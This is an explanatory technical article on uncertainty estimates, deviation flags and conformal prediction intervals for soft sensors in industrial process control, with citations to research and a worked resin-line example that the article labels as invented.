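# Uncertainty estimates and deviation detection for auditable AI in industrial process control

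## What the models predict and why a single number is not enough

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quality value of a product, such as viscosity or purity, from measurements the plant already takes, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Semiconductor makers call this virtual metrology. Factories use these models to get an estimate within seconds, because measuring the quality value directly is usually slow or expensive, or destroys the part. But whoever acts on the estimate also needs to know how far off it could be and whether the plant is still running under the conditions that produced the model's training data, which a single number can't show.

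Plants read temperature, pressure, level and flow every few seconds, but a laboratory result on product quality may come only every 30 minutes, according to *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022). *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla et al., 2024), a survey of the process industries, gives longer intervals of one sample per eight-hour shift or per day. *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes* (2021) mentions gaps of up to a week, although disturbances can upset the product within minutes. One of its examples is polymer viscosity, the essential quality variable in polymer production, which laboratories can measure only offline and infrequently.

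Chip factories physically measure only a sample of their wafers (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*), and a model estimates film thickness or etch depth for the rest. Measuring more wafers would slow production and raise its cost dramatically, according to *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (2021). *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) aims to shorten what is probably the longest wait in this literature, the months of cleanroom work before anyone can measure a new light-sensitive transistor. When a test destroys the part, waiting does not help. A tensile test, for example, tears its specimen in two, so its result can only serve as an estimate for untested parts.

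This example uses an invented resin line and illustrative numbers. The customer accepts resin with a viscosity between 400 and 480 millipascal-seconds (mPa·s; water has about 1). Laboratory measurement takes four hours. The line keeps producing in the meantime, and a soft sensor provides the only viscosity figure.

Engineers can build such a model from physical laws, recorded plant data, or both. Most of the research uses recorded data. Lawrence and colleagues sorted 534 publications on data-driven methods from 2015 to 2023 by stage of development. Of these, 414 used industrial data, 107 used simulations, and only 13 reported a soft sensor in industrial use, though they note that companies may not publish what they run. Before installation, engineers usually check the model's correlation with laboratory values and its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size that gives large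 errors extra weight. Both figures summarise performance over a set of past cases, so a model that scores well can still be badly wrong about the current batch, and the operator cannot tell from these figures when that happens.

### Advice, release and control

How much this matters depends on how the prediction is used. In the mildest case, a person uses it as advice. Amirabgir and colleagues offer their model to process engineers choosing a recipe, call its accuracy across production runs modest, and describe it as a screening aid. They convert each prediction's uncertainty into a tier of trust, so that engineers can see how much to rely on it. If the prediction is poor, an engineer still has a chance to object.

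That chance shrinks when the prediction replaces a test. Medicine makers in the EU can do this formally through real-time release testing, which uses data gathered during production in place of routine testing of the finished product. *Revised Annex 17* (2018) reports that the rules for it would come into operation in December 2018. Real-time release testing covers more than soft sensors, but it can include models. *FDA Expectations concerning Real Time Release Testing (RTRT)*, an account of a presentation on the American regulator's position, lists surrogate models for time-consuming measurements among those in use. According to the same account, a manufacturer whose real-time result fails has to investigate the failure first and should not simply substitute an end-product test. The plant therefore needs a fallback, an action defined beforehand for when it may not use a prediction. Without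 one, an error in the model can lead directly to an escape, an out-of-specification product that the plant accepted.

The most demanding use is control. Lawrence and colleagues write that once a soft sensor has given reasonable results online for some time, engineers use it as a measuring device in a control loop. The controller then adjusts the plant according to the estimate. If the estimate on the resin line is too high, the controller thins resin that was fine and continues until a laboratory result exposes the error. In *Expressing uncertainty in neural networks for production systems*, Multaheb, Zimmering and Niggemann (2021) argue that the system has to quantify the uncertainty itself because no expert interprets the output before the machine acts on it.

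### Limits for the product and limits for the process

A prediction leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a limit, and factories use two kinds that newcomers often confuse. Specification limits are the bounds within which the customer or regulator accepts the product, which are 400 and 480 for the resin. Control limits show whether the process is behaving as it usually does. According to JMP's software manual *Work with Control Limits* (2021), control limits come from the data, while specification limits come from the customer or the design.

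By convention, control limits are three standard deviations either side of the process mean. Walter Shewhart introduced this convention in 1931 as a compromise between catching real changes quickly and avoiding too many false alarms. Schaeffers (2026) notes in *Beyond the Statistics* that about 0.27% of the points from a perfectly stable process still fall outside these limits by chance. Schaeffers works for a vendor of process-control software, and his article responds to a manual published in July 2026 by the American and German car industry bodies, AIAG and VDA. The manual lets companies choose other confidence levels, but Schaeffers advises most companies to keep the traditional one.

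Control limits ought to be the tighter pair, but nothing guarantees it. The standard check is the capability index in NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute:

$$C_p = \frac{\text{USL} - \text{LSL}}{6\sigma}$$

Here USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits and σ is the standard deviation of the process. When the index is 1, the natural spread of the process equals the width of the specification. On the resin line the specification is 80 mPa·s wide, so even a perfectly centred process needs a standard deviation below about 13.3 to keep its control limits inside the specification. The index does not account for centring. NIST's worked example has a specification of 8 to 20, a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. The index is exactly 1, which looks acceptable, but three standard deviations above the mean is 22. A value of 21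 would therefore be within the normal variation of the process, but the product could not be sold because it would be outside the specification. A batch can also meet the specification but lie outside the control limits, and an engineer should then find out what changed.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated frequency, say nine times in ten. Each interval applies to one prediction for one batch, and the decision to release that batch depends on whether the interval fits inside the specification.

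### Noise in the process, ignorance in the model

Such an interval can be wide for two different reasons. *Modeling and Uncertainty* (Mowbray, Vallerio and colleagues, 2022) explains them using a soft sensor for the viscosity of molten polymer, an example close to the resin line. Some of the error comes from variation in the process and its instruments, so two batches with the same screw speed, temperature and pressure readings still come out slightly different. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of information and which more data does help reduce. The engineers may have chosen the wrong form of model, or had too few batches to estimate its parameters precisely.

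The two problems call for different spending. If noise dominates, retraining on another hundred batches will do little, and the money should go into a better instrument or a steadier process. If the model has seen too few batches of one product grade, some extra laboratory tests on that grade may be the cheapest fix.

The line between the two depends on which inputs the model receives. Amirabgir and colleagues had data from thirteen to fourteen production runs of a single device, and found that roughly half of the variation in its gain, the amplification it delivers, lay between runs. The recipe stays the same within a run, so a model given only the recipe can reach only limited accuracy, and much of the difference between runs is noise relative to its inputs. Measuring what changes from run to run could make part of that noise predictable. A wafer's place in the sequence also affected gain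 substantially within individual runs, but the direction of the effect varied between runs, so a model that pooled all the runs averaged the effect almost to zero.

Noise also changes with how the plant is running. Multaheb and colleagues point out that a large gap between predicted and measured values may be unremarkable in an operating mode where the plant normally fluctuates a lot. The same gap in a quiet mode would be a warning. The size of an error alone is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty.

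### Confident and wrong

A prediction interval is based on past data, which may no longer represent the process. Drift is a change over time that can degrade a model. Following the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Qualitätsmanagement* (2026), a volume on AI in quality management from the German car industry association VDA, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between the inputs and the result. The causes it lists are ordinary: a new material lot or supplier, a machine update, an ageing sensor, or a change of shift. Choi and colleagues show drift in real wafer data, where sensor readings rose gradually and the measured quality values shifted higher from month to month.

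A model's prediction can be wrong even when its interval is narrow. The soft sensor is a formula that calculates viscosity from sensor readings, and the interval is calculated from the same readings or from past errors. Suppose a new raw material thickens the resin but leaves temperature, pressure and feed rate unchanged. The formula will return the same viscosity with the same narrow interval, although the true viscosity has risen. Or suppose the readings move into a range that no training batch reached. A method that gives every batch the same interval width will use that width here too, although none of the errors used to set it came from this range.

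Mowbray and colleagues give a similar warning. If the plant moves its screw speed into a new range, the parameters that fitted the old range will probably need to be estimated again, and models built purely from data are the most vulnerable to this problem. They argue from how parameter estimation works, not from a measured failure in a plant, so their argument shows that the danger exists but not how often it occurs. VDA adds a more general caution about confidence scores, which are the probabilities that many models attach to their outputs. A model can assign 99% to a prediction that is wrong.

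Some models offer partial protection. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a variance along with each prediction, produces wider intervals as the inputs move away from the training data, which is one reason Amirabgir and colleagues chose it. But a change in the raw material that no sensor registers will not widen the intervals, because the variance depends on the model's inputs.

A plant needs a deviation flag as well as an interval. The flag signals that current inputs do not resemble the training data. Engineers compute it from the inputs alone, using statistics that measure how unusual a set of readings is. A wide interval without a flag means that conditions are familiar but predictions under them are known to be imprecise. A laboratory test resolves the uncertainty for that batch. A narrow interval with a flag is harder to handle, because its width comes from past errors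 made under other conditions and nobody has shown that it still applies. Widening the interval by an arbitrary factor would not fix this. Predictions can also be wrong when there is no flag, because concept drift can leave every input looking normal. In that case, only later laboratory results will reveal the drift.

### From prediction to record

In operation, these steps run in a fixed order. When a batch is ready, the model predicts its viscosity from the sensor readings. The system then puts an interval around the prediction, for instance by conformal prediction, which sets the width from past errors. Next it compares the readings with the training data and raises a flag if they do not match. A rule that the plant wrote in advance uses the prediction, the interval and any flag to determine whether to accept the batch, hold it or go to the fallback, which may be a laboratory test or a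 return to the conventional controller. Finally, the system stores a decision record with the inputs, the model version, the prediction, the interval, any flags, the action and the reviewer's name. It must store the original interval and flags because an updated model may well give different ones a month later.

The record makes the system auditable. In quality management, VDA defines auditability as the ability to document, assess and check an AI system's decisions, processes and results in a traceable way, both within the company and by outsiders such as customers, certification bodies and authorities. VDA distinguishes this from auditability under the EU AI Act, which it treats as a legal obligation for systems that the law classes as high-risk, and it advises companies to document the two separately. A resin maker whose system is not classed as high-risk may still have a customer who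 wants to know why a particular drum left the factory.

### Three batches

The engineers of the resin line trained their soft sensor on 200 batches. They kept 99 later batches with known laboratory results out of training and used them as a calibration set to determine the width of the intervals. Three new batches are now waiting for laboratory results, which will not arrive for four hours.

The soft sensor predicts a viscosity of 445 mPa·s for batch A, well inside the specification, and 468 for batch B, 12 below the upper limit. Its prediction for batch C, 442, is the closest of the three to the middle of the specification, but that batch contains raw material from a new supplier.

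On the predictions alone, all three pass and C looks best. But the plant also needs to know whether it can ship A without waiting for the laboratory, whether a margin of 12 is enough for B, and how far it can trust the 442 for C, given that none of the 299 batches used to build the model and its intervals contained that material.

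## Estimating the uncertainty of a prediction

The resin line's soft sensor predicts a viscosity of 445 mPa·s for batch A. To put a range around that prediction, the engineers need to estimate how far the true viscosity could lie from it. Some methods return a standard deviation, and others return the two ends of the range directly. The methods also differ in how much laboratory data and computing time they need. The resin figures below are again invented.

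### Gaussian processes

With only 200 training batches, a Gaussian process is a natural first choice. It needs the sensor readings and laboratory results of every training batch, plus a kernel, which is a function that turns the distance between two sets of readings into a measure of how similar the two viscosities should be. To predict a new batch, the model compares it with all the training batches and combines their results, giving more influence to similar ones. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the mean and variance for a new input:

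$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s_*^2 = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

Here y contains the measured viscosities minus their average, K contains the similarities among the training batches, and k* contains the similarities between the new batch and each training batch. The noise variance is σ², and I is the identity matrix. The variance s² covers only the uncertainty about the underlying curve. A measured value also contains noise, so its variance is s² + σ².

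Suppose a line has a single training batch, which came out 10 mPa·s above average, the noise variance is 25, and the variance assumed before seeing any data is 100. A new batch with identical readings has a similarity of 100, so the model predicts 100/125 × 10 = 8 above average, with a variance of 100 − 100²/125 = 20. If the readings are further away and the similarity drops to 50, the prediction is 4 above average and the variance is 80. At zero similarity, the model predicts the average, with the full variance of 100. The variance grows with distance from the training data because the subtracted term, which is that data's contribution, shrinks to zero.

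The variance calculation does not use the measured value of 10. *Many-Body Coarse-Grained Interactions using Gaussian Approximation Potentials* (2016), a work on molecular simulation, therefore treats the variance as a measure of distance from the training points. It also warns that if the noise setting σ² is too small, the model fits the noise in the training data and then gives a very small variance near those points. Engineers usually fit σ² to the data, but with few batches the estimate can be wrong. The standard version of the model also uses one σ² everywhere, which does not suit a plant that fluctuates more in some operating modes than in others.

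Amirabgir and colleagues used a Gaussian process for their small set of production runs because it works directly from the available observations and has few parameters to estimate. They compared its predictions within known runs with its predictions for a run left out of the data, and took the difference as a sign of run-to-run variation. A resin maker could make the same comparison with raw-material lots.

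Exact Gaussian process regression is slow on large data sets because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records (*Scalable Variational Bayesian Kernel Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, 2019). Doubling the number of records makes it take eight times as long.

### Quantile regression and quantile forests

Quantile methods estimate the ends of the range directly, without estimating a variance. The 95% quantile is the value below which 95% of results fall, so 90% of results fall between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Quantile regression fits a separate curve for each end by penalising errors unequally. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for a result one unit above the curve and 0.05 for a result one unit below, so training moves the curve up until only about 5% of the results lie above it. The range can be lopsided and can widen in noisy operating modes,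 and the method does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. But only about ten of the resin line's 200 batches would lie above the upper curve, which is very little data to fit it with, and curves trained separately can cross.

A quantile regression forest estimates both ends of the range with one model. Like an ordinary random forest, it consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts the batches into small groups, called leaves, by questions such as whether the temperature exceeded a threshold. An ordinary forest predicts an average, whereas a quantile forest keeps the individual training results and gives each training batch a weight. In every tree, the training batches that share a leaf with the new batch split a weight of one equally, and the forest averages these weights over all trees. It then adds up the weights in order from the lowest training result to the highest. The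 lower end of the range is the result at which the sum reaches 5%, and the upper end is the result at which it reaches 95%.

Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2024), in *Quantifying and explaining machine learning uncertainty in predictive process monitoring*, tested such a forest using records of 48,577 production steps from a German maker of vessel components. The forest predicted how long each step would take, rather than product quality. Its intervals contained 94.9% of the durations in the validation data and 91.2% in later orders. They also contained 99.7% of the durations in the training data, but this is not a useful test because the forest had stored those durations.

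The authors also sorted the predictions by the width of the interval relative to the predicted duration. In the later orders, the narrowest group of intervals contained 89.3% of the true durations and the widest group 94.4%. The narrowest intervals therefore missed the true duration almost twice as often as the widest ones, and a planner is most likely to act on a prediction without checking it when its interval is narrow.

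A forest also cannot return a value that does not appear in its training data. If no training batch was above 475 mPa·s, the upper end of the interval stays at or below 475 mPa·s, however unusual the readings are.

### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually neural networks that start from different random weights or see different resamples of the data. Each network returns a predicted value and a variance for the noise it expects. The total variance is the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted values:

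$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2$$

M is the number of models, μ and σ² are each model's prediction and noise variance, and μ̄ is the average prediction. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and the second epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge). Five models might return the following for batch A:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
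|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted viscosity (mPa·s) | 441 | 443 | 445 | 447 | 449 |
| Predicted noise variance | 37 | 39 | 41 | 43 | 45 |

The average prediction is 445 and the average noise variance is 41. The predictions differ from their average by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these differences average 8. The total variance is 41 + 8 = 49, so the standard deviation is 7. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from about 433.5 to 456.5.

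If the five predictions had been 433, 439, 445, 451 and 457, with the same noise variances, the average would still be 445, but the second term would rise from 8 to 72 and the standard deviation to 10.6. Almost two thirds of the variance would then come from disagreement between the models, which more laboratory results from similar batches might reduce.

Agreement among ensemble members is weaker evidence of a reliable prediction than it seems, because networks trained on the same data can end up computing nearly the same function. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the ensemble then underestimates its uncertainty. Repulsive ensembles counter this with a term in the training objective that penalizes similarity between members. According to *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), it is not always clear when and why an ensemble gives reliable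 estimates. Adding models also does not help detect a raw-material change that no sensor registers, because all the models receive the same inputs.

### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a handful of trained models. The engineer chooses a prior distribution, which is updated with the training data to give a posterior distribution, where weights that fit the data well are more probable. To make a prediction, the system draws many sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network with each, and combines the outputs with the same variance formula as an ensemble.

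Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, so the quality of the uncertainty estimate depends on the approximation. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, which is fast but introduces a bias when the posterior has a more complicated shape. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores the posterior step by step and approximates it accurately with enough samples, but each sample requires repeated passes over the whole data set. Haußmann and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference for judging methods that need less computation.

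Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, and engineers normally disable it for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input perhaps 50 times, and uses the spread of the predictions as the model uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this amounts to approximate variational inference. A plant whose network already uses dropout doesn't have to retrain it. But the spread depends on the share of units switched off, which engineers may have chosen for other reasons, and it doesn't include process noise unless the network also predicts that noise.

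*In-situ and Non-contact Etch Depth Prediction in Plasma Etching via Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of a Bayesian network that predicts how deeply a plasma has cut into a semiconductor wafer. Of the validation samples, 68.25% lay within one predicted standard deviation, almost exactly what a normal distribution implies, and 7.94% lay outside two, compared with an expected 4.6% or so. The paper calls the estimates reliable. Its percentages would fit a validation set of only 63 samples, with five outside two standard deviations where about three would be expected. A difference that small could easily be chance. A plant concerned about rare large errors would need a much bigger test to judge the estimates.

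### Choosing a method for a plant

The number of labelled batches is usually the first limit on the choice of method. Sensor records without a laboratory result do not count as labelled, so even chip factories can be short of usable data, as Choi and colleagues note.

A Gaussian process is a strong choice when there are a few hundred labelled batches and a modest number of inputs. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends it for up to about 10 to 20 inputs when the goal is calibrated uncertainty, and ensembles or dropout for problems with many inputs where an exact Gaussian process is infeasible. That advice comes from economic modelling, but the mathematics behind it also applies to factory data.

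*Knowledge Discovery in Large-Scale Batch Processes through Explainable Boosted Models* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger data set from Michelin's rubber-mixing line, with 35,525 batches and 316 inputs per batch. An exact Gaussian process would need a similarity matrix with about 1.3 billion entries, which would take up roughly 10 gigabytes at standard precision, and the calculation would take over five million times as long as for 200 batches. The team chose a boosted model, a sequence of decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and set its intervals from past errors. Cutting the inputs to 58 lowered the model's mean squared error by 17%, but 58 is still well above the range recommended for a plain Gaussian process. Approximate Gaussian processes exist for larger data sets, but they add another approximation that has to be checked.

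Training an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computing as training one, but a plant can do it overnight. The ensemble also needs five runs per prediction, and dropout may need 50. The resin line has time for either, because it needs only one prediction per batch. A controller that updates every second on modest hardware may only have time for one run, which favours quantile regression or a single network that also predicts its noise. Evidential deep learning is designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from a single run, but Haußmann and colleagues note that researchers have questioned its epistemic part, which may not disappear even with unlimited data.

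Finally, the choice of method depends on whether anyone will use the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The total is enough to decide whether batch A may leave the factory. The separate values matter when deciding whether to buy more laboratory tests or a better sensor. Quantile methods do not provide these values, so an engineer who needs them has to use one of the other methods.

### How far to trust the split

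The variance formula always produces two numbers, but they do not necessarily measure two different things. As the transistor runs showed, what counts as noise depends on the inputs the model receives.

Amirabgir and colleagues found a less obvious case in the same data, in a batch of 45 wafers, about twice the usual number. Wafer position and gain had a weak positive correlation of 0.25 across the whole batch, but the correlation became −0.47 when they restarted the position count at the 26th wafer. The batch had probably been processed in two loads of 25 and 20 under a single identifier, though no loading records exist to confirm it. Some of the apparent noise was therefore structure that the identifier had hidden. Their estimate that roughly half of the variation lies between runs is also imprecise because it rests on so few runs. When they resampled the runs, the 95% interval for that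 share was 3% to 74%.

The calculation can also mix the two parts. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes a small network with Monte Carlo dropout, trained on artificial data that were clean on one side and noisy on the other. The network underestimated model uncertainty on the noisy side. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared a wide range of estimators and found that the two components were so closely correlated that the formulas did not separate them in practice. Both papers studied classification, where the model picks a category and the split uses a different formula, and the benchmark covered only two data sets. Their results give reason for caution with soft sensors, but they do not show how badly the split fails there.

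An engineer can check the split without relying on the formula. Repeated laboratory tests of the same batch show the measurement noise, and repeated batches at the same settings show how much variation the process adds. If the model's noise term is far from these figures, the engineer should not base a purchase on it. The engineer can also retrain the model with 50 more batches, which ought to shrink the epistemic part.

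### A sampler that claims to need no calibration

The approximations are imperfect, so many engineers correct the resulting intervals with a calibration set, which uses a third of the laboratory results on the resin line. Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* that a better approximation of the posterior would make this correction unnecessary.

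The method is a Bayesian neural network with a new way of sampling the weights. One part of the soft sensor predicts the quality value and another predicts the noise, which may vary with the input. A separate network, the diffusion sampler, learns to steer random paths that start at zero and each end at a complete set of weights for the soft sensor. Training penalises heavy steering and end points that explain the data badly, with the aim of making the end points follow the posterior distribution. The system then draws several sets of weights and combines their predictions.

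The first of the two industrial tests used a simulation of a 100,000-litre penicillin fermentation. The soft sensor estimated the concentration of phenylacetic acid from Raman spectra, which record how the liquid scatters laser light. The researchers trained it on 60 batches under manual or open-loop operation and tested it on 30 in which a controller acted on a soft sensor's estimates. This split is sensible because it resembles the step from development to use. However, the researchers filled the gaps between offline measurements by interpolation, so many of the "true" values in the test are estimates.

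The second test used data from a real ammonia plant. The model predicted the residual carbon monoxide from 26 process measurements. Carbon monoxide poisons the catalyst, and the plant measures it offline by gas chromatography. The model was trained on the first 80% of the samples and tested on the last 20%.

The main measure was the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual coverage over many levels. The table gives this error in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. Each method used 64 models or samples, except the single network, which predicts noise but does not estimate model uncertainty. Langevin sampling and Stein variational gradient descent are two other ways of drawing weights from a posterior.

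| Method | Penicillin simulation | Ammonia plant |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampler | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Variational inference | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Ensemble | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Stein variational gradient descent | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| Single network | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Langevin sampling | 20.4 | 2.0 |

The diffusion sampler did best in both columns and was also the most accurate. With only four samples on the ammonia data, Stein variational gradient descent had a lower calibration error than the diffusion sampler (0.6 against 0.9), but its predictions were less accurate. The other methods ranked differently in the two tests. Variational inference came second on the simulation and second to last on the real plant, where both it and dropout did worse than the single network. Adding an estimate of model uncertainty can evidently make intervals worse, and a method's ranking on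 one process does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

The claim about calibration is harder to accept. The researchers ran every method without later calibration to compare them on equal terms, so the study has no calibrated competitor. It also leaves out Gaussian processes and quantile methods. Its results show that the diffusion sampler is better calibrated than the other tested methods before any adjustment, but not that further calibration would add nothing. On the simulation, the largest gap between nominal and actual coverage at any level was 7.2 percentage points. If coverage fell short by that much at the 90% level, about 17 true values in 100 would lie outside their intervals instead of 10.

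An earlier paper with the same first author recommended the opposite. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CSVE*, proposed making calibration a standard step for all such methods, after predicting the silicon content of iron from a blast furnace using 10,000 samples. Once calibrated, Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest calibration error of the four methods, 1.1 points, although its predictions were the least accurate. The furnace and the ammonia plant are different problems, so the difference between 1.1 and 10.6 can't be attributed to calibration alone. Still, the furnace result shows that a simple correction can give even a crude method well-calibrated intervals without improving its point predictions.

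Laboratory results are expensive, so the new method has good reason to avoid using them for calibration. But it saves less than it seems to, because a plant still needs laboratory results that the model has not seen. Comparing the intervals with those results is the only way to find out whether the plant's own error is nearer 0.8 or 4.3 points.

### What the estimates assume

Batch A's range of 433.5 to 456.5 is a 90% interval only if the errors follow a bell curve, the five networks learned the noise correctly, and their disagreement reflects what they could not learn from 200 batches. A Gaussian process would replace the last two assumptions with a choice of kernel and noise setting. A quantile forest depends on the past batches in the same leaves being a fair sample of the new batch's possible outcomes, and a Bayesian network depends on a reasonable prior and a good approximation of the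 posterior.

A plant may violate any of these assumptions, and the model's output will look the same. The assumptions matter most where data are missing. Haußmann and colleagues ran a simple one-variable test of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network, a repulsive ensemble and a network with intervals set from past errors. All four came close to their stated coverage inside the training range, but deviated from it once the test included points outside that range.

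If an auditor asked why the resin maker calls this a 90% interval, the resin maker could so far only describe the model. The customer wants to know how often such intervals have contained the laboratory value. The engineers can measure this on the 99 batches they set aside, but not on the 200 training batches, because the model was fitted to those.

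## Turning an estimate into an interval with a known hit rate

Split conformal prediction sets the width of a prediction interval from the soft sensor's errors on 99 calibration batches, which the resin line's engineers kept out of training. Each error is the distance between the sensor's prediction and the laboratory result. The method works with any model, and the errors don't have to follow a normal distribution. However, the new batch and the calibration batches must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order.

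The plant first chooses α, the share of misses it will accept. The stated coverage is then 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure, which for a soft sensor looks like this:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and make no further changes to it.
2. Predict each of the n calibration batches and note the absolute error, which is the distance between prediction and laboratory result in either direction.
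3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.
4. Predict the new batch, then add and subtract that error.

On the resin line, n is 99 and α is 0.10, so k is 100 × 0.90 = 90. In this invented example, the 90th smallest error is 18 mPa·s and the largest is 31 mPa·s. The last column of the table uses the largest error, which the procedure selects at α = 0.01.

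| Batch | Prediction | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 445 | 427 to 463 | 414 to 476 |
| B | 468 | 450 to 486 | 437 to 499 |
| C | 442 | 424 to 460 | 411 to 473 |

Batch A's intervals fit inside the specification of 400 to 480 at both levels. Batch B's do not, because its 90% interval ends 6 above the upper limit. Batch C looks as good as A, but the calculation doesn't account for its new supplier.

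The ensemble in the previous section gave batch A a 90% range of 433.5 to 456.5, which is 23 wide instead of 36. That range is too narrow unless A is easier to predict than most batches.

### Why the coverage holds

Suppose batch A's laboratory result has arrived, so its prediction error can be added to the 99 calibration errors to make 100. The same model made all 100 predictions and was trained on none of these batches. If the batches are exchangeable, A's error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. Each rank has a chance of 1 in 100, so A's error has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest.

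A's laboratory result lies inside the interval when its error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when A's error is among the 90 smallest of all 100. With a rank of 90 or lower, at most 89 calibration errors are smaller than A's, so A's cannot exceed the 90th. With a rank of 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration errors are smaller, and A's result falls outside. In general, if no two errors are equal:

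$$P(\text{result inside interval}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Tied errors, which are common when a laboratory rounds to whole numbers, can only raise the coverage. The formula uses n+1 because the new batch is ranked along with the n calibration batches. With 100 calibration batches, the 90th smallest error would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the rule uses the 91st.

The proof does not rely on any property of the model. A soft sensor that predicted 440 for every batch would reach the same coverage with much wider intervals, so good coverage alone does not show that a model is good. But the model must be final before anyone looks at the calibration errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if engineers compare two models on the calibration set and keep the one with the smaller errors. Engineers can keep the guarantee by making that choice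 with the training data.

Higher coverage needs more calibration cases. For α = 0.01, k is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the resin line has just enough batches and must use its largest error. With 98 batches, k would be 98.01, rounded up to 99, but there would be no 99th error, so only an infinitely wide interval would satisfy the guarantee. The minimum is 9 cases for 90%, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%. A 99% interval from 99 cases also depends entirely on the batch with the largest error. If somebody mistyped that batch's laboratory result, every 99% interval would have the wrong width, while the 90% intervals would hardly change.

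### When batches are exchangeable

Independent draws from an unchanging process are exchangeable, and so is a random sample from a fixed stock of drums. Exchangeable batches need not be independent. If the laboratory's viscometer reads 3 mPa·s too high on every batch, the results share an error, but every order is still equally likely. The interval then covers the viscometer's reading rather than the true viscosity.

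The training batches can come from a different period, because exchangeability only has to hold between the calibration batches and the new ones, given the finished model. The resin line's 99 calibration batches are later than its 200 training batches. This does no harm and probably helps, since the calibration errors reflect how the model performs on recent production.

The way a plant chooses batches for laboratory testing affects whether its calibration batches are exchangeable with future ones. If operators test a batch only when something looks wrong, the calibration set consists of suspicious batches, whose errors may be larger than those of ordinary production. A plant that tests every tenth batch regardless of how it looks can more reasonably assume exchangeability, although drift can still make later batches differ from earlier ones.

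In *Applications of Conformal Regression on Real-world Industrial Use Cases*, Uddin and Löfström (2023) predicted the weight of moulded lawnmower parts at Husqvarna, a maker of garden and construction machinery. They used 15 process variables and data from 3,438 moulding cycles, 516 of which formed the test set. All the conformal methods they tried reached valid coverage at the 95% level. However, the weight may vary by only about 0.29%, and they could not yet tell whether the intervals were narrow enough to be useful.

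Their other case was weekly demand for shipping containers, which had a seasonal pattern and a recent upward trend. Only one of the conformal variants came close to its stated 90% coverage. A time-series method that does not require exchangeability covered 80% of the results at a stated 99%, or 90% when it added new errors as they came in. These results come from demand planning rather than quality control, and the test set for the conformal variants had only 51 cases, but a gap of 19 points is hard to attribute to chance. The later discussion of drift covers methods that adjust the interval width over time.

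### What the 90% does and does not promise

The guarantee is an average over exchangeable cases. If a plant repeated the whole exercise many times, with a fresh calibration set and a fresh batch each time, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the laboratory result. But a plant has only one calibration set, and the long-run coverage it gets from that set may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the distribution of this coverage for independent batches from an unchanging process. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and about a 46% chance of being below 90%. Using the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th reduces that chance to about 6% but widens the intervals. With about 900 cases, the standard deviation would fall to 1 percentage point.

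The 90% hit rate is an average across batches, and batches with A's temperature, pressure and feed rate may be easier or harder to predict than average. When the readings are continuous, no method can fix this without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method guaranteeing a 90% hit rate at every possible combination of readings, whatever the process, would have to return infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time. Past batches almost never have exactly the same readings as a new one, so without further assumptions they cannot rule out any viscosity at those readings.

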